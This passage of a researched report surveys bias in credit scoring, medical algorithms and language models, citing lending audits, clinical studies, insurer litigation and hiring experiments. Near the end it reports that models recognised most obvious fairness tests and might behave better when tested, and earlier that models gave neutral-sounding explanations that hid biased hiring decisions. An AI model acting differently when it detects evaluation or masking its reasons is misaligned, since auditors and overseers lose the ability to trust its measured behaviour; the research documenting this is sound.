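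More flexible models can even reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson cite this warning from Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, who examined machine learning in credit markets in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). A flexible model sorts people more finely than a simple one, so some applicants move up and others move down, and those who move down may come mostly from one group.

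### Two ways to measure fairness, and why they conflict

Lawyers say a rule has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but burdens one protected group more than another. A common first check is to divide one group's approval rate by the other's. If a lender approves 42% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign.

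The check is crude. If everyone lenders did not turn down in 2023 counts as approved, the mortgage figures above give approval rates of 83.4% for black applicants and 94.2% for white ones. The ratio is 0.89, which passes, even though black applicants were almost three times as likely to be refused. *MASCA* (2025) reports a small test of a credit system built from language models. The lowest approval rate for any ethnic group was 87.5% of the baseline, which also passes, but changing only the applicant's gender changed the outcome in 14 of 115 cases.

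A ratio can also be low when the lender has done nothing wrong, because one group may be less able to repay. Courts have therefore required more than a low ratio. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that a person suing must identify a specific practice that causes a significant disparity. The lender can then defend the practice as necessary for a legitimate purpose, and the only purpose courts have accepted is judging creditworthiness.

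Another test of a score is whether it is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. If 90% of white applicants with a given score repay, so should 90% of black applicants with that score. But even a calibrated score can lead a lender to reject many more borrowers who would have repaid in one group than in another.

Imagine two groups of 100 applicants and a score that is either high or low. In both groups, 90% of people with high scores would repay and 50% of people with low scores would. The lender approves everyone with a high score and nobody else.

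| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores (approved) | 80 | 40 |
| Low scores (rejected) | 20 | 60 |
| People who would repay | 72 + 10 = 82 | 36 + 30 = 66 |
| People who would repay but get rejected | 10 | 30 |
| Share of reliable borrowers rejected | 12% | 45% |

A given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups, and the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. Reliable borrowers in Group B are still refused loans much more often, because more of that group have low scores and half of the people with low scores would have repaid.

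The lender could even out the last row by approving 44 of Group B's 60 low scorers at random. About 22 of them would repay, so the lender would reject only 8 of the group's 66 reliable borrowers, or 12%. But the other 22 would default, and people in Group A with the same low score would still be rejected.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that this conflict arises whenever groups repay at different rates and the score predicts imperfectly. Such a score cannot be calibrated and also balance both kinds of error between the groups. The dispute over ProPublica's count of wrongly flagged defendants involved the same conflict. The maker of the software that predicted reoffending replied that a given score meant the same risk for black and white defendants.

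Leaving out race and sex can prevent a score from being calibrated. Coots and colleagues audited about 80,000 personal loans made in 2019 through an American online platform that approves and prices loans automatically. Loans priced correctly for their risk should earn similar returns from every group. Loans to black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Black borrowers were therefore paying slightly too little for their risk, and women were paying too much.

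The platform would not share its risk score, so the researchers built their own from the same inputs. Without race or sex, their model underestimated how often black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but using them would have been illegal for a lender and would have lowered approval rates for black applicants by 3 percentage points. Blattner and Nelson saw little benefit from adding such information, but they measured how well a score distinguishes between members of a group, not whether it is too high or too low for the group as a whole.

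The audit covers only one lender, and because it tests prices, it cannot show whether the platform unfairly rejected anyone. The platform also had to infer borrowers' race and sex from their names and addresses. Even so, the audit is useful evidence that an algorithm's errors do not always hurt minorities.

### Software compared with loan officers

The mortgage market allows a more direct comparison between people and software. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, charge lenders a set price for credit risk and then take on that risk. Lenders therefore have no risk-based reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same category.

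Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this system to show that Latino and black borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equal risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. In a 2019 version, they had put the total at $765 million and the difference on home-purchase loans at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). That difference adds about $240 a year to the interest on a $300,000 loan.

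Online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had about the same price gaps as traditional lenders on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gaps were smaller on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. The 2019 version of the paper suggested that algorithms might set higher prices where borrowers have fewer lenders to choose from. Courts have rejected such market forces as a justification for unequal prices.

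Software seems to do better at deciding who gets a loan. In the 2019 version, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject at least 740,000 minority applications between 2009 and 2015, but they found no discrimination in approvals by online lenders. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same loan officer. Automated underwriting, in which software assesses the application, was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. Lenders that automate may differ from others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

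Software may also have only a modest amount of discrimination left to remove. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that differences in measurable risk explained most of the racial gap in denials in recent years. Only 1 to 2 percentage points of the gap remained, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of that. Government underwriting software that had no information about race also approved minority applicants less often. These applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they owned.

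On balance, automation has probably made mortgage approvals somewhat fairer and made less difference to prices. It has not removed inequalities in wealth and credit history, and a model that treats equally risky applicants the same will reproduce those inequalities in its decisions.

### Large language models as loan officers

The online lenders in these studies used software designed for credit. Large language models can pick up prejudice from their training text, and banks are starting to use them for many other tasks. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested how such models would assess mortgage applications. They took 1,000 real applications and made six versions of each, changing only the applicant's race (black or white) and credit score. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

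GPT-4 Turbo approved the black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than the white ones and suggested interest rates 35 basis points higher. A drop of about 120 points in a white applicant's credit score would have reduced the chance of approval by the same amount. The gaps were larger among applicants with low scores. All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher rates for black applicants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a black one.

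Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap from 35 basis points to 14. Telling it to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Lenders would not normally give the model an applicant's race, so indirect clues are a more realistic test. When Bowen and colleagues used names that people strongly associate with black or white Americans, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates.

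Later audits have produced mixed results. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of those with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically black names, a difference of two applications. The small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 also treated the two sets of names equally.

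The same Llama model did much worse when Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood. They copied 8,373 real applications from areas with large minority populations, keeping the applicant's finances but moving the home to a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. For Hispanic areas of New York, Llama denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. Two of the other three models also denied the originals significantly more often in most comparisons.

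The fourth model, Mistral 7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it listed "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies. "Other" doesn't tell applicants what problem they could fix or dispute, such as having too much debt.

Instructions against bias were less dependable here than in the 2025 study. Llama's average gap in denials fell from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6 when it was told to ignore the neighbourhood, but rose to 14.1 when it was told to act as a fair-lending examiner. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, had already argued that instructions might hide bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the models' internal calculations, which reduced the gap in loan terms between black and white applicants by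 about a third on average and by up to 70%.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their design may exaggerate the effect. Public mortgage records do not include credit scores, so the models had less financial information than a real lender would and may have relied more on the neighbourhood. The prompt also included the percentage of minority residents. All four models were small, and lenders are more likely to use larger ones. Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to use an off-the-shelf language model to make mortgage decisions, and Cook and Kazinnik say that doing so is not standard practice. These audits are good evidence of a risk, but they do not show that anyone has already been denied a mortgage because of a language model.

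### What American law now requires

The main federal law on credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. For decades Regulation B, which sets out the Act's detailed rules, recognised disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July.

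According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed it. The Federal Trade Commission then stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims too, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

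President Trump had given the administration's reasons in an April 2025 executive order, where he argued that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses to consider race to keep their numbers racially balanced. The audit of the online platform partly supports this, since the correction that worked there required information about race and sex. But intentional discrimination is hard to prove against a model that has no such information, so the change removes the federal tool best suited to addressing discrimination by algorithms. Lenders must still give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and Agarwal and colleagues think an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking that rule.

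The courts may yet reverse the change. It is unclear whether judges will accept the bureau's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). On 29 October, the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the rule. They argue that credit discrimination persists and that the bureau has abandoned protections against it, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims.

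The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and some American states have their own AI laws. States can also use older consumer-protection laws against lenders. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

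## How does bias arise in medical AI, and whom does it hurt?

Hospitals use software to choose patients for extra care, read scans and summarise notes, and insurers use it to predict how long someone will need treatment. As in lending, these programs learn from records that reflect past unequal treatment. Unlike a refused borrower, who learns of the refusal, a patient whom the software ranks too low may never know they were considered.

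### A program that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems run care programmes that give people with several serious illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients by how much they are likely to need one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms for identifying patients who need extra care. The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what the patient would cost the following year. The hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically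 put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Calibration is one of the fairness measures that can conflict with others.

But black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending went on surgery and specialists, and more went on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system and prejudice among doctors. Because their care cost less, black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection,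 they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Both figures are shares of the selected group, not of all black patients. Reaching 46.5% would also require knowing in advance how ill each patient will be, which no real program can do. When the researchers trained new programs on the hospital's data, black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the program predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. A realistic correction would have nearly doubled their share but left it far below 46.5%.

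Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking people at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that these findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. This is less of a concern because the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health and cost together, which reduced the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How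 Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

Detecting the problem has become easier too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to work out which outcome a program should predict to minimise this bias. The original figures still clearly show how a sensible-looking choice can cause bias, and predicting cost was standard across the industry when the paper appeared. But they describe a program as it worked more than a decade ago, so they are poor evidence of how hospitals rank patients in 2026.

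### Too few patients and missed diagnoses

A program can also be biased because it was trained on too few patients from a particular group. Training usually reduces the total number of errors, and a group that makes up 2% of the records contributes little to that total. *Ideal algorithms in healthcare* points out that records from a single hospital may over-represent some groups, and that the resulting errors do the most harm when they are all in the same direction. If a program always overestimates how dangerous heart surgery is for black patients, for example, fewer of them will get operations that would have helped.

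More data can fix that problem, but it cannot correct wrong diagnoses in the records. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and doctors have diagnosed 80 of the men but only 60 of the women. The records list 40 sick women as healthy, and a program trained to match them will learn to overlook women like these. It will also look accurate if researchers test it against the same records, because those records contain the doctors' mistakes.

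Following patients to see who becomes ill gives a more accurate standard for testing medical AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) used this method to test Google's software for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). The researchers ran the software on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months, so they could count cancers that radiologists had missed but that appeared later. The software flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, slightly fewer than the radiologist's 95.2%. The researchers found no systematic disparities between demographic groups.

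Medical AI is therefore not always biased, even when it learns from an unequal health service. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to adjust the threshold for flagging a scan. A hospital cannot assume that accuracy or fairness results from elsewhere will hold for its own patients.

### Changing only the description of the patient

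Researchers test large language models for medical bias much as they test them for lending bias, by changing only how the person is described. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic description.

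The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they suggested mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. Patients described as rich were more likely to get recommendations for advanced scans such as CT and MRI. The models recommended more care for some of these groups, but an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric referral can also hurt a patient.

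*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found a larger gap in a narrower test. Wong gave three models the same symptoms (a persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and varied only the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 6.7% of young women to the emergency room and 96.7% of men of the same age. The figures were 6.7% and 66.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 0% and 23.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap disappeared at age 65.

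The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that is most common in women of childbearing age. For the men, they still listed a tumour as a possible diagnosis. The condition's higher frequency in young women justifies the difference in diagnosis but not the difference in urgency, because the condition can permanently damage a patient's sight and the symptoms alone cannot rule out a tumour. The models also rated the women's cases about as severe as the men's. Wong used only one set of symptoms, so we cannot tell from his figures how often such gaps occur across medicine.

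*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center took records of real emergency-room patients who looked equally sick on arrival, and paired those who later got worse with those who did not. They asked AI models which patient in each pair should go first. In 221,556 tests, adding a single stigmatising detail led the models to move some of the patients who were about to get worse down the queue.

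Bias can be less obvious when a model summarises notes for someone else to act on. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made a male and a female version of social workers' notes on each of 617 older people in London, then had several models summarise both. Google's Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and called men's cases "complex" 167 times and women's 105 times. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The model had left out women's illnesses and seldom invented any for the men.

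A care manager who reads only the summary may well conclude that the man needs help sooner. But Rickman did not test whether care managers reach different decisions, and Gemma's overall imbalance was modest, since the men's summaries had about 5% more words on physical health. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Both were small models from 2024, so for a council buying such software, the study's most useful lesson is that similar products can differ greatly in bias.

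### Chatbots that advise the public

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot without any doctor checking the answer. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each to the chatbot under 16 conditions. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

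ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but missed others, including a dangerous complication of diabetes, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. When a description played down the patient's symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect.

That last result seems to contradict Wong's, but the two studies tested different products, and an average over 60 cases can hide a gap that appears with only one set of symptoms. Bias and dangerous advice are also separate problems, though people often confuse them. Removing all bias from a chatbot would not make it safe, since ChatGPT Health gave dangerous advice in this test without detectable bias.

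Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that this threat has gone unnoticed while the world debates whether AI will destroy the human race. Their main evidence is the NOHARM study, which compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a benchmark from 29 doctors. Advice that could cause severe harm made up 8.9% of answers from the best model, GPT 5.5, and 24.5% from the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. "Unnoticed" seems wrong, given the series of medical studies on this danger, but the error rates are high enough to justify the alarm.

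Medical advice can cause harm only if someone follows it, and people do not use chatbots the way researchers test them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group without a chatbot. The models are now old, but the gap between how they performed alone and how people performed with them is a reason to distrust any test that leaves users out.

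In one small study with real patients, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 people while doctors watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The doctors never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if 3% of such conversations were dangerous, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 98. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

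### Insurers that use algorithms to predict care

The most prominent American lawsuit over medical algorithms concerns denied insurance claims. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of the government's insurance for older people, from a UnitedHealth Group company. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before an algorithm determined that it was complete. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

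The algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these estimates override doctors' judgement. Potter reports that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, set a target in 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction, and that employees who missed the target risked discipline.

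UnitedHealth's Optum division says the tool is only a guide to what care a patient may need. According to a spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, coverage depends on the patient's plan and the criteria set by the agency that runs Medicare. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial but denies liability.

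The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all denials, but it does suggest that many wrongful denials go unchallenged. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to figures Potter cites. That is roughly 300,000 reversed denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

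A Senate investigation found in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The timing alone doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, because a company that wants to cut costs may buy software and tighten its rules at the same time.

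The evidence that could settle this may be in documents that a judge in March 2026 ordered UnitedHealth to hand over. The court has dismissed most of the original claims, but the plaintiffs can still argue that the company broke a promise in its policies that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The court has not yet certified the case as a class action. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana faces a similar class action over the same tool, and Cigna is defending a case over a different system.

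The allegation is that software replaced individual judgement, not that it treated one race or sex worse than another. If it is true, the people hurt are mostly old and recovering from serious illness, and least able to pursue an appeal.

### Biased answers and injured patients

Many studies have found bias in the output of medical AI. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* and found that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias had found it. The true proportion of biased systems is probably lower, since researchers are more likely to publish a bias than the lack of one. Bias also appears outside American models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found, for instance, that Qwen judged women to need less pain medication.

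There is much less evidence that bias has changed the care people receive. Obermeyer and colleagues provide some of the best, because they could see who joined a real programme. Most tests of language models use written cases, so there is no patient to follow, and in practice a doctor might ignore the biased advice.

Measurements of injury are rarer still, and none of the bias studies described here followed patients to count how many became sicker because software treated their group differently. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that black patients' worse blood pressure and diabetes implied death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively, than those of white patients with the same score. Those figures reflect how much sicker the black patients already were. Estimating how many deaths the software caused would also require knowing who missed a place in the programme because of it and how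 much the programme would have helped them.

The evidence doesn't support any particular number of deaths from biased medical AI, but that doesn't mean there were none. Sick people lost places to healthier ones in programmes that hospitals consider effective.

### The cost of withholding a useful tool

In at least one case, the benefits of medical AI have been tested much more strongly than its harms. A Swedish trial randomly assigned the mammograms of about 106,000 women either to two radiologists, the usual practice, or to radiologists working with AI. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

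In the percentages, a missed cancer is one that appeared between one screening and the next. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers and missed about 1.6, while ordinary screening found 5.0 and missed about 1.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding additional cancers, and the 12% drop in missed ones was not statistically significant. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful, although some might never have made anyone ill.

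A health service that could get similar results but refused to use the software would miss about 140 more cancers for every 100,000 women it screened. The trial did not measure deaths, so the exact number of lives lost is unknown, but if early detection saved even one in 20 of those women, the refusal would lead to seven deaths. Breast cancer kills about 700,000 women a year worldwide. The software also saves reading time, which matters because several countries have too few radiologists to read every scan twice, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

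These deaths are easy to overlook because a woman whose cancer the software would have caught has no way of knowing it. They also complicate the case for banning a tool as soon as someone finds bias in it. Suppose a program finds ten additional cancers per 10,000 women in one group and five in another. It widens the gap between the groups, but withdrawing it would leave both worse off. The case for withdrawal is much stronger when the program does worse for one group than the doctors it replaces, which a hospital can only find out by checking the program's results for each group separately.

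## What harm does generative AI do now?

Generative AI can cause harm in more ways than the scoring programs that banks and hospitals use, and the figures people quote for these harms do not all measure the same thing. Many are counts of images, conversations or job applications, which show how many people might have been harmed, but few are counts of people who actually were.

### How a model learns bias

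A large language model begins by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If that text mostly calls nurses "she" and engineers "he", the model will make the same guesses, because they usually match the text. Image models learn in a similar way from pictures with captions. If a user asks for a picture of a judge without specifying sex or skin colour, the model chooses both. When Bloomberg tested the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2023, about 3% of its pictures of judges showed women, although 34% of American judges were women.

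African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that it makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, and that the filters developers use to clean their data remove it disproportionately.

Developers then train the model on human ratings. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model, so the raters' prejudices can pass into the finished product.

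*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same conversations in mainstream English and in African American English. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect. One conversation began with a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. In mainstream English, a reward model preferred the answer that refused, but in the dialect it preferred the one that gave the PIN away.

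All 17 also scored mainstream answers higher than machine translations of them into the dialect. But on pairs of texts written by people, nine scored the dialect version higher and six scored the mainstream version higher. Some of the apparent bias therefore probably came from clumsy translation.

Developers who try to correct a bias can also go too far. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it depicted black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

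### Bias that direct questions miss

A model can give fair answers to questions about race and still make unfair decisions. The best-known demonstration is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English or standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked the models what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

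When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives they most strongly favoured were all positive, but those they most strongly favoured for writers of African American English were all negative. Across the models, the associations with the dialect were worse than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys going back to 1933. The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who spoke the dialect, compared with 22.8% of those who spoke standard English.

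Training on human ratings had improved the direct answers but not changed the associations with the dialect, so an auditor who only asked GPT-4 for its views on black people would have found nothing wrong.

Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short self-introductions in both dialects. All 19 rated the writers less hireable in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. In a separate test, Törnberg changed only the first name in a set of biographical sketches. All 19 models rated people with black names more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, but 18 rated the people with black names less self-disciplined.

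Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias auditors most often look for (lower hiring scores for black names) and left the rest. His results fit that explanation, but he did not examine how developers trained the models. Real applicants would probably face a gap smaller than 30 points, because he packed the texts with features of the dialect and few people write job applications that way.

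Language models may show more dialect bias when they compare people directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects grew when the models saw both tweets at once, as they might when ranking candidates. Naming the dialect generally widened the gap further, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. But when the models rated each tweet separately, naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of the three, so the disagreement may come partly from how the researchers prompted the models.

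### Screening job applicants

Human recruiters provide a baseline for judging hiring software. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively white names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings, gave the two candidates in each pair the same history but different names, and asked each model whether to call them. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the human gap. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.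 OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, favoured no group by race or sex.

A preference for black or female applicants is still bias, because a name has nothing to do with the job. The bias can be much larger than Gao and colleagues found. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models simple hiring tasks with instructions not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of black and female candidates. The models explained these decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so a manager who read the explanations would not have noticed the bias. Adjusting the models' internal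 calculations brought every gap below 2.5 percentage points.

Women do worse than men when AI models estimate salaries. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them older, on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The men's estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher, even though the work history, education and skills were identical. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test that gave both versions the same wording, some models still gave a higher estimate to the version with a man's name, title and pronouns.

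The most careful test of current models, reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), found no reliable difference between racial groups in any of its 36 planned comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. Black and white job applicants made the shortlist at rates only 0.2 percentage points apart.

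In any such study, the models may recognise the test and behave better. When asked what the request was for, these models described 89% of the obvious tests as checks for fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the names among applications of varying quality. The models described only 2% of these tests as fairness checks, and still showed no racial gap. Candidates at the top of the list ranked slightly higher, an effect about as large as any demographic difference. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field, with names as the only clue to demographic group, so it doesn't contradict the findings on dialect.

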